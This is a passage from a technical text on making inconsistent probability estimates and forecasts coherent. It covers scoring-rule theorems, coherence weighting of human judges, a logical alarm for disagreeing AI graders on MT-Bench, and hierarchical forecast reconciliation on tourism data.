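An auditor who finds incoherent probabilities can at least improve them. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Seiringer and colleagues (2009) proved that for every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set with a lower total penalty under every possible outcome. A coherent set can't be improved in this way. The theorem extends de Finetti's result for squared error to any continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected penalty only by stating the probabilities they believe. Squared error, which the Brier score uses, is proper, but absolute error isn't. Predd and colleagues show that under absolute error, someone who believes an event has a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for saying 0.6 but only 0.47 for saying 0.65.

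They illustrate the theorem with probabilities of 0.95 for one event and 0.55 for another that must happen whenever the first does. Suppose the events are that the company's North region had more than 320 incidents and that it had more than 280. The nearest coherent answers, in squared distance, are 0.75 for both. The table adds the squared errors for the two questions:

| Incidents in the North | Penalty for 0.95 and 0.55 | Penalty for 0.75 and 0.75 |
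|---|---|---|
| More than 320 | 0.0025 + 0.2025 = 0.205 | 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125 |
| 281 to 320 | 0.9025 + 0.2025 = 1.105 | 0.5625 + 0.0625 = 0.625 |
| 280 or fewer | 0.9025 + 0.3025 = 1.205 | 0.5625 + 0.5625 = 1.125 |

The coherent answers score better in every row, by at least 0.08, which is the squared distance between the two sets of answers. Hess and Levine state the general rule that the improvement is at least the distance to the nearest coherent set of answers, if the distance matches the scoring rule.

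The proof resembles the one for sums. Each possible outcome can be written as a list with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't. These lists are the corners of the coherent set, which contains all their weighted averages. For squared error, moving from a point outside such a set to the nearest point in it brings you closer to every point in the set, including the corner that represents the actual outcome. For other proper scoring rules, Predd and colleagues replace squared distance with a Bregman divergence, a more general measure of distance that they derive from the scoring rule.

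The guarantee covers the total penalty, not the penalty on each question. In the first row of the table, the penalty on the first question rises from 0.0025 to 0.0625. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes a more worrying case, due to Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson. Someone knows that a trick coin lands heads with probability 0.7, and states 0.7 for heads but 0.6 for tails. Under squared error, the coherent pairs that beat these answers whichever way the coin lands all put heads between about 0.53 and 0.57. Moving to the nearest coherent pair, 0.55 and 0.45, lowers the total penalty but makes the only correct answer wrong. Least squares likewise changed the correct regional counts when only the North's was wrong.

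The choice of scoring rule also affects the correction. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to an event and 0.11 to its opposite. Correcting under squared error gives 0.94 and 0.06. The logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes far more, gives about 0.97 and 0.03. Even under one rule, several coherent sets of answers may score better than the original. In the example with the North, 0.6 and 0.9 would also score better than the original in every row, and the theorem doesn't show whether those answers are closer to the truth than 0.75 and 0.75.

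The guaranteed improvement can be tiny. For the three stock forecasts, correcting the mismatch of 0.0334 lowers the total squared penalty by about 0.0004. Even if the corrected probabilities were exactly right, the expected penalty would still be about 0.64, because the return is uncertain. If they were badly wrong, the expected penalty would be higher, and the correction would barely reduce it.

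The theorem also assumes that the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a mind reader who makes an event happen if you assign it a probability of 0.8 and its opposite 0.1, but otherwise arranges for your forecast to be inaccurate. There, the incoherent answer scores best. A more realistic case would be a forecast of a bank failure that prompts customers to withdraw their money.

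### Alarms from disagreeing votes

Many answers in AI oversight are verdicts rather than probabilities, as when several models grade the same pieces of work. De Finetti's test checks whether any probability distribution could produce all the answers. For verdicts, one can similarly check whether any answer key would make all the judges accurate enough. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj, 2024) uses this idea to build an alarm for tests whose questions have two possible answers, and Corrada-Emmanuel extended it in 2025 to questions with more.

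Suppose two judges mark 100 pieces of work as pass or fail. The auditor requires each judge to be right on more than half of the work that deserves to pass and more than half of the work that deserves to fail. The auditor doesn't know how many pieces deserve to pass, but a program can try every number from 0 to 100.

In one case that Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues consider, the first judge passes 60 pieces and the second passes 20. If 60 pieces deserve to pass, the second judge has found at most 20 of them and falls short of the requirement. This rules out 60, but the program has to check other values. If 39 pieces deserve to pass, the second judge could be right on 20 of those 39 and on all 61 others, and the first judge could be right on all 39 and on 40 of the 61. Both would then meet the requirement, so the alarm does not go off.

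Now suppose the first judge passes 90 pieces and the second passes 10. The first judge can meet the requirement only if more than 80 pieces deserve to pass, and the second only if fewer than 20 do. No answer key lets both judges meet the requirement, so the alarm goes off. With this requirement and 100 pieces of work, the alarm goes off only if the judges' numbers of passes differ by at least 50.

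Comparing the judges piece by piece makes the alarm more sensitive. Two judges might each pass 50 pieces but disagree on every piece. Their totals would match, but at most one of them would be right about each piece. Their accuracies on the work that deserves to pass therefore add up to at most 100%, so they can't both exceed 50%.

Corrada-Emmanuel's main example uses 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges decide which of two chatbot outputs is better, A or B, or call a tie. One judge was a panel of the benchmark's authors and the other was GPT-4. Their votes were as follows:

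| | GPT-4: A | GPT-4: B | GPT-4: tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors: A | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Authors: B | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Authors: tie | 1 | 6 | 3 |

An answer key for 25 comparisons can have 351 combinations of A, B and tie counts. Corrada-Emmanuel reports that none of them lets both judges be at least 50% right on every label, and in the longer 2025 paper puts the alarm threshold even lower, at about 46%. The published votes do not support either figure. Suppose the correct answer is A in the six comparisons where either judge chose A, B in the ten where both chose B, and a tie in the three where both called one. Of the remaining six, suppose five are B and one is a tie. Both judges are then right at least two-thirds of the time on every label, with the authors right on 5 of 6 As, 10 of 15 Bs and all 4 ties, and GPT-4 right on 4 of 6 As, all 15 Bs and 3 of 4 ties.

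The votes prove that at least one judge is no more than two-thirds right on at least one label. GPT-4 chose A four times and called three ties, and the authors chose B ten times. For both judges to exceed two-thirds on every label, the key could contain at most 5 As, 4 ties and 14 Bs. That makes 23 comparisons, fewer than they judged. The alarm goes off only if the auditor requires both judges to be more than two-thirds right on every label.

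The judges' actual performance was much worse. Corrada-Emmanuel built an answer key from the votes of other human experts, with 4 As, 14 Bs and 7 ties. The authors matched this key on only 25% of the As, and GPT-4 matched it on only 14% of the ties. Each judge scored well below 50% on at least one label, but an alarm set at 50% would not have gone off.

The alarm never goes off falsely as long as a correct key exists, because that key is among those the program tries. If the questions have no correct answers, the alarm shows only that no key would make all the judges good enough. Corrada-Emmanuel suggests examining human experts this way too, by reporting the highest accuracy they could all have given their disagreements.

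The alarm doesn't show which judge is faulty because that depends on the unknown answer key. If one judge passes 90 pieces and the other passes 10, the first meets the requirement if 85 pieces deserve to pass, and the second meets it if 15 do. The alarm also can't detect errors the judges share, because when they agree on everything, an answer key that matches their votes gives each of them a perfect score. Corrada-Emmanuel and colleagues recommend using enough judges that they are unlikely to all fail together, though that helps less with AI models that had similar training.

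Outside information about the key can overcome some of these limits, much as an external total does for counts. If the auditor knew that 60 of the 100 pieces deserved to pass, the program would need to try only that value. The alarm would then go off for the judges who passed 60 and 20 pieces, and it would identify the second as the one who fell short. In the MT-Bench example, knowing that seven comparisons were ties would be enough. GPT-4 called only three ties, so it can have been right on at most three of the seven, or 43%.

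## Experiments with human judges: making probability estimates coherent

For every incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that scores better whatever happens, but the improvement may be tiny, as it was for the three stock forecasts. Psychologists and engineers have measured the improvement for human judges. They ask the judges for the probabilities of logically related events, make the answers coherent without using the outcomes, and then score both versions against the outcomes, which they already know or learn later.

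### The coherent approximation principle

Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed the coherent approximation principle, which replaces incoherent probabilities with the nearest coherent set, a step known as coherentization. A researcher collects the estimates and lists the logical relations among the events. A program then looks for probabilities that satisfy these relations with the smallest total squared change to the estimates.

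Suppose a judge gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 to three outcomes, exactly one of which must occur. They add up to 1.3, so the nearest coherent set is 0.1 lower for each: 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The distance between the two sets is

$$d = \sqrt{0.1^2 + 0.1^2 + 0.1^2} \approx 0.17$$

and the total squared penalty falls by $d^2$, or 0.03, whichever outcome occurs. Equal subtraction doesn't always work, because probabilities can't be negative. If the judge had said 0.9, 0.5 and 0.05, subtracting 0.15 from each would leave the last at −0.10. The nearest coherent set is then 0.7, 0.3 and 0.

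The same procedure can combine the answers of several people. If every judge is coherent and answers the same questions, the result is their average. If they answer different questions, the averages can be incoherent even when each judge is coherent. Predd, Kulkarni and colleagues, in *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability*, give an example with two events, such as Google's shares beating the market and the US economy growing. Alice puts their chances at 75% and 20%. Bob gives 60% for the first and 40% for both together. Chris gives zero for the second and for both together. The averages are 67.5% for the first event, 10% for the second and 20% for both, which is impossible because both events together can't be more likely than the second alone. The nearest coherent set of probabilities puts the second event and the combination at 15% each. Decomposition can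 easily produce incoherent averages like these, since different people answer different subquestions.

Large problems have too many combinations of outcomes for a direct calculation, and Osherson and Vardi's search program took hours on a panel of ordinary size. Predd and colleagues instead divide the events into small overlapping groups, such as an event and its opposite, or two events and their combination. Their program makes each group coherent in turn and repeats the cycle, because adjusting one group can disturb another that it has already corrected.

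For example, suppose a judge gives 95% to event A, 0% to event B, 60% to A and B both happening, and 90% to B not happening. The program first adjusts the estimates for A, B, and "A and B", which moves B and "A and B" to 30% each. B and its opposite now add up to 120%, so the program lowers them to 20% and 80%. That puts B below "A and B" again, and the next adjustment moves both to 25%. Later rounds give 23.75% and 23.4%, approaching a limit of 23.3%. Here the limit is the coherent set nearest to the judge's original estimates, but in general the method guarantees only that every group ends up coherent and that no step increases the total squared penalty.

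Checking only small groups of events can also miss an inconsistency among many events, like the one among the three regions that each had a 40% chance of coming first. In practice, the loss of accuracy was small. When Predd and colleagues used the method to correct each judge separately on the largest of five sets of forecasts, with 1,598 different events, the average Brier score was 0.273, compared with 0.272 for an exact calculation. The method took about ten seconds on that set.

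### Forecasts of weather, shares and basketball

Osherson, Shafir and colleagues (1997), in *Probability bootstrapping*, fitted coherent probabilities to people's incoherent judgments in two subject areas. The fitted probabilities were closer to the observed frequencies than the original judgments. Osherson, Lane and colleagues (2001), in *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, then asked college students for the chances of simple and compound weather events. No student's estimates were coherent, but each student's estimates were close to a coherent set that was reliably more accurate under squared error.

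The theorem about coherent rivals guarantees some improvement under squared error, however little the judge knows. The experiments add evidence about the size of that improvement and about measures of accuracy that the theorem doesn't cover.

Predd and colleagues report both for five panels. Each judge gave probabilities for 34 events, 10 of them simple and 24 of them combinations such as "A and B" or "A or not B". Business students forecast share prices, other students forecast economic indicators, basketball fans forecast two Houston Rockets games, and Houston homeowners answered questions about local property and pollution. The table gives four versions of the average judge's Brier score. The last two columns use the panel's combined forecasts instead of the judge's own.

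| Panel | Judges | Original answers | Each judge corrected alone | Simple average of panel | Panel corrected together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares | 47 | 0.309 | 0.273 | 0.286 | 0.245 |
| Economic indicators | 31 | 0.243 | 0.220 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Basketball, first game | 29 | 0.239 | 0.205 | 0.203 | 0.188 |
| Basketball, second game | 36 | 0.228 | 0.207 | 0.196 | 0.191 |
| Houston homeowners | 17 | 0.318 | 0.257 | 0.234 | 0.220 |

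Correcting each judge alone lowered the score by 9% to 19%. Simple averaging did better on every panel except the one on shares. Correcting the whole panel together did best on every panel, but its advantage over simple averaging was only 0.005 for the second basketball game, compared with 0.041 for shares.

As a baseline, answering 50% to every question gives a Brier score of 0.25. The business students and the homeowners did worse than this, even after individual correction. The jointly corrected share forecasts scored 0.245, barely better than the baseline.

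Predd and colleagues also measured how well the forecasts separated true events from false ones, by subtracting the average probability given to events that didn't happen from the average given to events that did. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this gap will grow, but correcting each judge separately increased it on all five panels. For shares it rose from 0.064 to 0.109, and for the homeowners from 0.129 to 0.210. Some of this gain may come from logic alone. "A and B" can't be true more often than A, so lowering an inflated probability for "A and B" tends to help even if the judge knows nothing about either event. Correcting all of a panel's judges together produced a smaller gap than separate correction on four of the five panels, and for economic indicators the gap was no larger than in the original answers.

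### When the parts add up to too much

People's probabilities are often incoherent in a predictable direction. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler offered an explanation in 1994, which they called support theory. On this view, people judge how much evidence supports a description of an event, rather than the event itself. If $s(A)$ is the support for a hypothesis and $s(B)$ the support for its alternative, the judged probability is

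$$P(A, B) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A) + s(B)}$$

A description that lists specific possibilities usually brings more evidence to mind than a general one. Suppose a machine has exactly one of three faults, and each has a support of 2 when someone names it. If "one of the other faults" has a support of 3 instead of 4, each named fault gets a probability of 2/(2 + 3), or 40%, and the three probabilities add up to 120%. But one named fault and "one of the other faults" get 40% and 60%, which add up to 100%. So support theory predicts coherent answers for two-way splits and totals above 100% for splits into three or more parts.

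Psychologists call this the unpacking effect, and it can be large. In two experiments on forecasts of terrorism, undergraduates estimated either the probability of any attack or the separate probabilities of an attack by Al Qaeda and an attack by others. On average, the separate probabilities added up to 2.4 times the probability of any attack. Both figures were estimates, so the parts may have been too high or the whole too low. Parts that cover every possibility avoid this ambiguity because their probabilities must add up to 1.

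An experiment with 50 British intelligence analysts used a split of this kind. Each analyst read about a prisoner from a fictional region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The description gave 12 clues, such as the prisoner's age and languages, and how common each attribute was in each tribe. The analysts gave the probability that the prisoner belonged to each tribe, and then the probabilities that the prisoner was friendly or hostile. Two tribes counted as friendly and two as hostile. Using Bayes' theorem and treating the clues as independent within each tribe, the experimenters calculated the correct probabilities for the four tribes as 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%.

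Half the analysts used Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a standard intelligence technique in which analysts rate each piece of evidence against each hypothesis. Their probabilities for the four tribes added up to 1.77 on average, compared with 1.54 for the other analysts, although this difference could be due to chance. The probabilities of friendly and hostile added up to 0.95 and 0.98 in the two groups, so they were roughly coherent on the two-way question but badly incoherent on the four-way version.

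Making the four tribe probabilities coherent reduced the mean absolute error from 0.23 to 0.15, or by 35%. Averaging all 50 corrected sets then reduced it to 0.09, which is 61% below the original. Correction therefore contributed slightly more to the total reduction (0.08) than averaging did (0.06).

Averaging alone couldn't have produced this result. The analysts' four probabilities added up to about 1.65 on average, so a simple average of their answers would be about 0.16 too high per tribe, and its mean absolute error would be at least that large. Only the correction removes this shared excess. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017) shows that correcting and averaging can give the same result in either order if the measure of distance suits the method of averaging. For squared distance and simple averages, this holds as long as the correction doesn't push any probability to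 zero. If averaging comes first in this experiment, it accounts for at most about half of the improvement.

Large percentage reductions in error can also make the analysts seem more knowledgeable than they were. When the experimenters applied the same correction to random numbers, the error fell by 36%, from 0.33 to 0.21. Giving each tribe 25% would have produced an error of 0.135, which is lower than the average analyst's error even after correction. Repeating the tribes' shares of the population would have produced an error of 0.095, about the same as the corrected average of all 50 analysts. The correction removed an obvious excess, but it couldn't determine which tribe was more likely.

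### Giving coherent judges more weight

Coherence weighting uses the size of each judge's correction as a clue to that judge's accuracy. Judges who need less adjustment get more weight in the average. In one common formula, a judge whose answers are a distance $d$ from the nearest coherent set gets the weight

$$w = e^{-\beta d}$$

where $\beta$ sets how severely the formula penalizes incoherence. If $\beta$ is zero, all judges count equally. If it is very large, the most coherent judge gets nearly all the weight.

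For example, take the judge whose 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 became 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and a second judge who gave 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, which is already coherent. With $\beta = 5$, the first judge has a weight of 0.42 and the second a weight of 1. The combined probability of the first outcome is

$$\frac{0.42 \times 0.5 + 1 \times 0.2}{0.42 + 1} \approx 0.29$$

compared with 0.35 if they count equally. With $\beta = 100$, it would be 0.2, because the first judge's weight would be practically zero.

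Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2011), in *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment*, took nearly half a million probability estimates that about 16,000 judges made about the 2008 US presidential election and weighted them by each judge's likely credibility. Both measures of credibility they used gave significantly more accurate forecasts than making the estimates coherent without weights, though with so many estimates even a small difference can be statistically significant. *Improving aggregated forecasts of probability* (2011) used the same data and found that adding fixed constraints to the correction helped, as did compensating for psychological bias in the judges' estimates. The second result suggests that making the forecasts coherent had left some of this bias in place.

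Karvetski, Olson and colleagues (2013), in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*, tested coherence weighting on general knowledge. They asked 58 psychology students about 60 topics, with four statements per topic. For the first person on the Moon, students gave the probability that it was Neil Armstrong, that it was not Armstrong, that it was Buzz Aldrin, and that it was one of the two. Thirty students saw related statements separated by all the other topics, while the other 28 saw them together. Using coherence to adjust and weight the answers improved accuracy by up to 30% over a simple average.

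Karvetski and colleagues got better results when they left out the pair of a statement and its opposite, and required only that the probabilities of Armstrong and Aldrin add up to the probability of either. Some people say 50% when they have no idea, and the pair doesn't expose them because 50% for a statement and 50% for its opposite are coherent. Someone who answers 50% for Armstrong, Aldrin and either is 0.29 away from coherence, and with $\beta = 10$ gets only about 6% of the weight of a coherent judge.

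*The Wisdom of the Coherent* (Collins, Mandel and colleagues, 2023) reanalysed these answers to find out when weighting helps. The researchers first made everyone's answers coherent, so any further gain had to come from the weights. They then simulated groups of up to 100 judges by drawing repeatedly from the original students, and tried three weighting formulas at three levels of severity. In the best case, weighting reduced the mean absolute error by 21.4% compared with equal weights.

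Weighting worked better when the related statements were far apart. Someone who knows that Armstrong was first will say 100%, 0% and 100% without having to remember earlier answers. Someone who is guessing will usually have forgotten those answers and give inconsistent ones. When the statements are together, a guesser can make the numbers add up, so coherence is much weaker evidence of knowledge.

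Confident mistakes are a serious problem for this method because they are coherent too. Suppose one person is certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia, and gives 100% to Sydney, 0% to Canberra and 100% to "Sydney or Canberra". Another person gives 40%, 50% and 70%, which coherentization changes to about 33%, 43% and 77%. With equal weights, their combined probability for Canberra is 22%. With $\beta = 10$, it falls to 10%, because the formula gives more weight to the person who is certain and wrong. Collins and colleagues found that severe weighting often produced coherent, certain answers, which were usually right but had large errors when they were wrong.

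Collins and colleagues used mean absolute error, which also favours such answers because it rewards people for stating more extreme probabilities than they believe. Some of the 21.4% may therefore reflect greater confidence rather than better knowledge. Karvetski and colleagues used the Brier score, which doesn't have this flaw, so their gains are better evidence that coherent students knew more.

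Collins and colleagues also reanalysed four experiments with 2,858 participants, who read about a fictional island with two species of turtle. The participants received some of the probabilities linking species and genes and had to work out the others. They could calculate the exact answers from these with Bayes' theorem, so anyone who reasoned correctly was both coherent and accurate. Weighting reduced the error by as much as 38.0% compared with equal weights.

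But four participants had answered 50% to everything. These answers were coherent but had an average error of about 0.25. In one version of the task, the most severe weighting was less accurate for simulated groups of 100 than for groups of 25, because larger groups were more likely to include one of these four participants. Among the intelligence analysts, who also had a Bayesian problem to solve, coherence weighting did slightly worse than equal weighting.

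The researchers knew the correct answers, so they could compare many weighting formulas. The figures of 21.4% and 38.0% are the best results from those comparisons. An auditor without the correct answers can calculate the same weights but can't tell which formula to use, or whether the most coherent judges are experts or confidently mistaken. Collins and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations per condition, but these reused the same people and questions, so they show how much the result depends on who is in the group, but not how often weighting would fail on a different subject.

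An auditor could instead choose the weights using questions with known answers and then apply them to the questions being audited, but the evidence for this is mixed. When Collins and colleagues weighted students by their coherence on other general-knowledge topics, the gains were small, and almost absent for students who had seen related statements together. The approach worked better on the turtle problems, where every question called for the same kind of reasoning. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* (Fan and colleagues, 2019) likewise found that weighting helped more on the questions used to set the weights than on unrelated ones. In that experiment, coherentization improved accuracy in every case, but the judges were still overconfident.

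### When biased answers add up to 1

Answering 50% to everything is an extreme form of a more common habit of spreading probability evenly across the possibilities. Fox and Levav's *Partition–Edit–Count* gives evidence that people often divide the possibilities into events they treat as interchangeable, remove any that the available information rules out, and count the rest. Someone left with three events gives each a probability of one third. Fox and Levav found that irrelevant information, small changes in wording and different groupings of the same events all affected people's answers.

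Craig Fox and Robert Clemen described a milder version in 2005. People may know something about the probabilities but still lean towards an equal share for each category on the list. This is called partition dependence, because the answers depend on how someone divided up the possibilities. A 1953 experiment on letter frequencies shows the same kind of pattern. People estimated how often each of the 26 letters appears in English. They overestimated rare letters and underestimated common ones, switching at a frequency close to 1/26, or 3.8%.

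Unlike the unpacking effect, this bias doesn't change the sum. Let $p_i$ be the correct probabilities for $n$ categories, and suppose a judge mixes them with equal shares, giving equal shares a weight of $v$. The answers add up to

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left[(1 - v)\,p_i + \frac{v}{n}\right] = (1 - v) + v = 1$$

whatever the value of $v$. The judge passes the check even if $v$ is 1 and the answers contain no information at all, and coherentization leaves them unchanged.

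Asking about the same event in two different partitions can reveal the bias. In the company with four regions, 300 of the 1,000 incidents were in the North, so a randomly chosen incident has a 30% chance of being from there. Suppose a judge's answers fall halfway between the true probability and an equal share. If the choices are "North" and "elsewhere", the equal share is 50%, and the judge says 40% for the North. If the choices are the four regions, the equal share is 25%, and the judge says 27.5%. Each set of answers adds up to 100%, but the two answers for the North differ.

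Coherentizing all six answers together gives 35% for the North, which is closer to the truth than 40% but further from it than 27.5%. The correct probability lies between the judge's two answers only because it lies between the two equal shares, 25% and 50%. If the North had 60% of the incidents, the judge would say 55% in the two-way split and 42.5% in the four-way split. The disagreement would again reveal a problem, but both answers would be too low, and so would any compromise between them.

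## Tests on recorded data: reconciling forecasts in a hierarchy

How good a compromise between inconsistent answers is depends on its weights. People who forecast sales, electricity demand or tourism can base the weights on experience, because they make similar forecasts every month and later learn the outcomes. *Hierarchical forecasting* (Nguyen, Vahid and Wickramasuriya, 2026) contrasts this with the national accounts, whose true values never become known. Recorded forecasts therefore show how much an addition rule can improve accuracy in favourable conditions, and how much of the improvement depends on past outcomes.

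### Four ways to make forecasts add up

Suppose three forecasters predict next month's overnight stays in a country with two tourist regions. One predicts 60,000 on the coast, another predicts 50,000 in the mountains, and the third predicts 100,000 in the whole country. The regional forecasts add up to 10,000 more than the national one. Nguyen and colleagues point out that the best possible forecasts from the same information always add up, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. The residual of 10,000 therefore means that these three can't all be the best forecasts from the same information.

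Forecasters call such unadjusted figures base forecasts. To reconcile them, they first write down how the series fit together. If $x$ lists the two parts and $y$ lists all three series with the total first, then

$$y = Sx, \qquad S = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The first row of the summing matrix $S$ adds the regions, and the other two rows copy them. The usual methods all have the form

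$$\tilde{y} = SG\hat{y}$$

where $\hat{y}$ holds the base forecasts and $\tilde{y}$ the reconciled ones. The matrix $G$ turns the three base forecasts into one figure per region, and $S$ then adds these up, so the result is coherent whatever $G$ is. The methods differ only in their choice of $G$.

Bottom-up reconciliation keeps the regional forecasts and ignores the national one, which gives 60 and 50 for the regions and 110 for the nation. Top-down reconciliation ignores the regional forecasts and divides the national one by fixed shares. If the coast usually gets 55% of the stays, the result is 55 and 45 for the regions and 100 for the nation. Ignoring the national forecast can be a serious loss because totals are often less noisy than their parts, as Steinmeister and Pauly (2024) observe in *Iterative Trace Minimization for the Reconciliation of Very Short Hierarchical Time Series*. They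 also repeat a common claim that the top-down method necessarily introduces bias. Nguyen and colleagues give a counterexample in which both parts have the same expected value, so an equal split adds no bias.

Rob Hyndman and colleagues proposed a method that uses every forecast in *Optimal combination forecasts for hierarchical time series* (2011). It applies least squares as before, but adjusts the stated total as well as the parts, which means $G = (S'S)^{-1}S'$. In the example, the reconciled coast and mountain figures have to satisfy two equations:

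$$2\tilde{x}_1 + \tilde{x}_2 = 60 + 100, \qquad \tilde{x}_1 + 2\tilde{x}_2 = 50 + 100$$

The solution is 56.67 and 46.67, with a total of 103.33. Each figure is a weighted average of the direct forecast (two-thirds) and the figure that the other two forecasts imply (one-third). For the coast, that is two-thirds of 60 plus one-third of (100 − 50).

Least squares treats all three forecasts as equally reliable. The minimum-trace method, or MinT, drops this assumption. Wickramasuriya, Athanasopoulos and Hyndman (2019), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation for hierarchical and grouped time series through trace minimization*, introduced it with the formula

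$$\tilde{y} = S(S'W^{-1}S)^{-1}S'W^{-1}\hat{y}$$

where $W$ is the covariance matrix of the base forecast errors. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, and the trace that MinT minimizes is the sum of the reconciled forecasts' error variances. The formula is equivalent to the weighted correction that economists use for national accounts, with the stated total as one more answer to adjust.

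Suppose the errors are independent and each regional forecast has four times the error variance of the national one. MinT divides the residual in proportion to the variances, with 4/9 going to each region and 1/9 to the national total, so it lowers each regional forecast by 4.44 and raises the total by 1.11. The reconciled forecasts are 55.56 and 45.56 for the regions and 101.11 for the total.

Correlated errors can greatly change the result. If the coast and national forecasts had nearly identical errors, these would cancel in the residual, leaving almost only the mountain forecast's error. MinT would then subtract nearly all of the 10 from the mountain forecast. Nguyen and colleagues describe the calculation as a regression of past forecast errors on past residuals. In the case with independent errors, past coast forecasts would have been too high by an average of 0.44 for each unit by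 which the parts exceeded the total, so MinT subtracts 0.44 from the current coast forecast for each unit of excess.

*Properties of point forecast reconciliation approaches* (Wickramasuriya, 2021) proves that when forecasts are unbiased and $W$ is correct, MinT's average squared error for each series is no higher than that of least squares or no reconciliation. In a single month, however, MinT can increase the total squared error, which least squares never does. Suppose the outcomes are 60, 50 and 110, so that only the national forecast was wrong. The total squared error is 100 before reconciliation, 67 after least squares, and 119 after MinT with the weights above. If the outcomes are instead 55, 45 and 100, these errors are 50, 17 and 2.

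### Results on tourism data

Researchers have tested these methods repeatedly on Australian domestic tourism, using monthly or quarterly estimates from a large telephone survey. A common version of the monthly data has 76 regions, which combine into 27 zones, 7 states and a national total. In the original MinT study, Wickramasuriya and colleagues concluded that the method works well on both simulations and Australian tourism data. *Forecast reconciliation: a review* (Athanasopoulos, Hyndman and colleagues, 2024) credits reconciliation with improving accuracy and covers applications in economics, energy, retail demand, demography and tourism. *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026) still calls MinT the state of the art for reconciling single-number forecasts.

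Nguyen and colleagues report more modest results for the national total. They fitted a standard statistical model to each of 112 monthly series from 1998 to 2019 and forecast up to 12 months ahead. With one of the two model types they tried, the existing methods, including MinT, hardly improved the national forecasts.

Nguyen and colleagues' own method did better. It predicts each outcome from all the base forecasts together, with weights learned from past data, whereas MinT adjusts the forecasts only in response to the residuals. With the same type of model, the best version reduced the mean squared error of the national forecasts by about 5% over the first six months and 6% over the whole year. Averaged across the hierarchy, the reduction was more than 10%. These figures may slightly overstate the improvement, because they come from the best of several versions, some of which made a few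 forecasts worse.

They suspect that researchers have given the addition rule too much credit. In most tests, each base forecast uses only the history of its own series, so reconciliation also pools information from different histories. To separate the effect of the rule from the effect of pooling, they simulated two parts that depended on the same hidden factor. When each base forecast used only its own series' history, the total mean squared error was 8.600. Least squares reduced it to 8.583 and MinT to 8.569, both improvements of less than half a percent.

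A second simulation used the same addition rule, but one regional forecaster knew the next value of the hidden factor. The total error was 7.776 before reconciliation, 7.508 after least squares and 4.343 after MinT. MinT reduced the error by 44% because the past errors showed that one forecaster was much better than the others, and the residual carried some of that forecaster's information to the other series. Copies of one AI model that read the same documents have no such differences in knowledge, so an auditor should not expect gains of this size from reconciling their answers.

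### Uneven gains and short records

Estimating $W$ takes a lot of data. A hierarchy with $p$ series has $p(p+1)/2$ different variances and covariances. Steinmeister and Pauly studied semiconductor sales with 110 series, which gives more than 6,000 of them, and had as few as 24 observations of each series. The usual remedy is shrinkage, which moves the estimated covariances towards zero and leaves the variances unchanged. According to Su (2025), the usual practice for forecasts several months ahead is to estimate the matrix from one-month-ahead errors and scale it up.

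Steinmeister and Pauly tested whether MinT still works with short records. They simulated hierarchies with eight parts, two levels of subtotals and a total. Each series had 15, 30 or 60 observations, and they held back the last few to score the forecasts. They also tested structural scaling, which doesn't need past errors because it assumes that a series made up of $k$ parts has $k$ times the error variance of a single part.

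When the parts had positively correlated errors, bottom-up, structural scaling and MinT all reduced the root mean squared error of the total by about 7% to 8%, but that of the parts by less than 1%. In another simulation, the parts contained large random movements that cancelled out in the total. The table shows the average change in root mean squared error there, for forecasts from exponential smoothing, a standard method that gives recent observations more weight:

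| Level | Series | Bottom-up | Structural scaling | MinT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | +29.4% | 0.0% | −3.1% |
| Larger subtotals | 2 | +15.5% | −3.0% | −3.9% |
| Smaller subtotals | 4 | +5.4% | −3.7% | −3.6% |
| Parts | 8 | 0.0% | −2.3% | −2.4% |

Bottom-up made the forecast of the total much worse because it replaced a fairly easy forecast with the sum of eight hard ones. MinT improved the forecasts slightly at every level. Structural scaling did nearly as well below the total, but with a different forecasting model and the positively correlated errors, it increased the parts' error by 0.8% on average.

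Wickramasuriya found similarly uneven results in a simulation with 36 parts, six subtotals and a total. With 100 past observations and positively correlated errors, MinT with shrinkage reduced the mean squared error by 28.0% for the total and 11.2% for the parts, but increased it by 0.9% for the subtotals. Least squares reduced it by 9.6% for the total and 3.7% for the parts, but increased it by 6.3% for the subtotals. The theorem that MinT makes no series worse on average assumes the true $W$, and here the program had to estimate it.

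A more flexible method did worst in this test. It drops the condition that unbiased forecasts must stay unbiased, and in theory its average error is even lower than MinT's. It reduced the overall error by 87.5% on the data used to choose its weights, but increased it by 9.2% on new data. An auditor who learns weights from a few dozen questions with known answers could overfit in the same way, and would need to hold back some of those questions to detect it.

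### What happens to a biased forecast

MinT is optimal only if the base forecasts are unbiased in a strict sense, meaning that past values of any series in the hierarchy can't help predict any forecast's error. Nguyen and colleagues call this "a very strong requirement" and note that most tests violate it, since each forecast is usually based on only one series.

Wang, Hyndman and Wickramasuriya (2024), in *Optimal forecast reconciliation with time series selection*, split the expected squared error into a bias term and a variance term. If $b$ is the bias of the base forecasts and $\bar{x}$ the expected values of the parts, the split is

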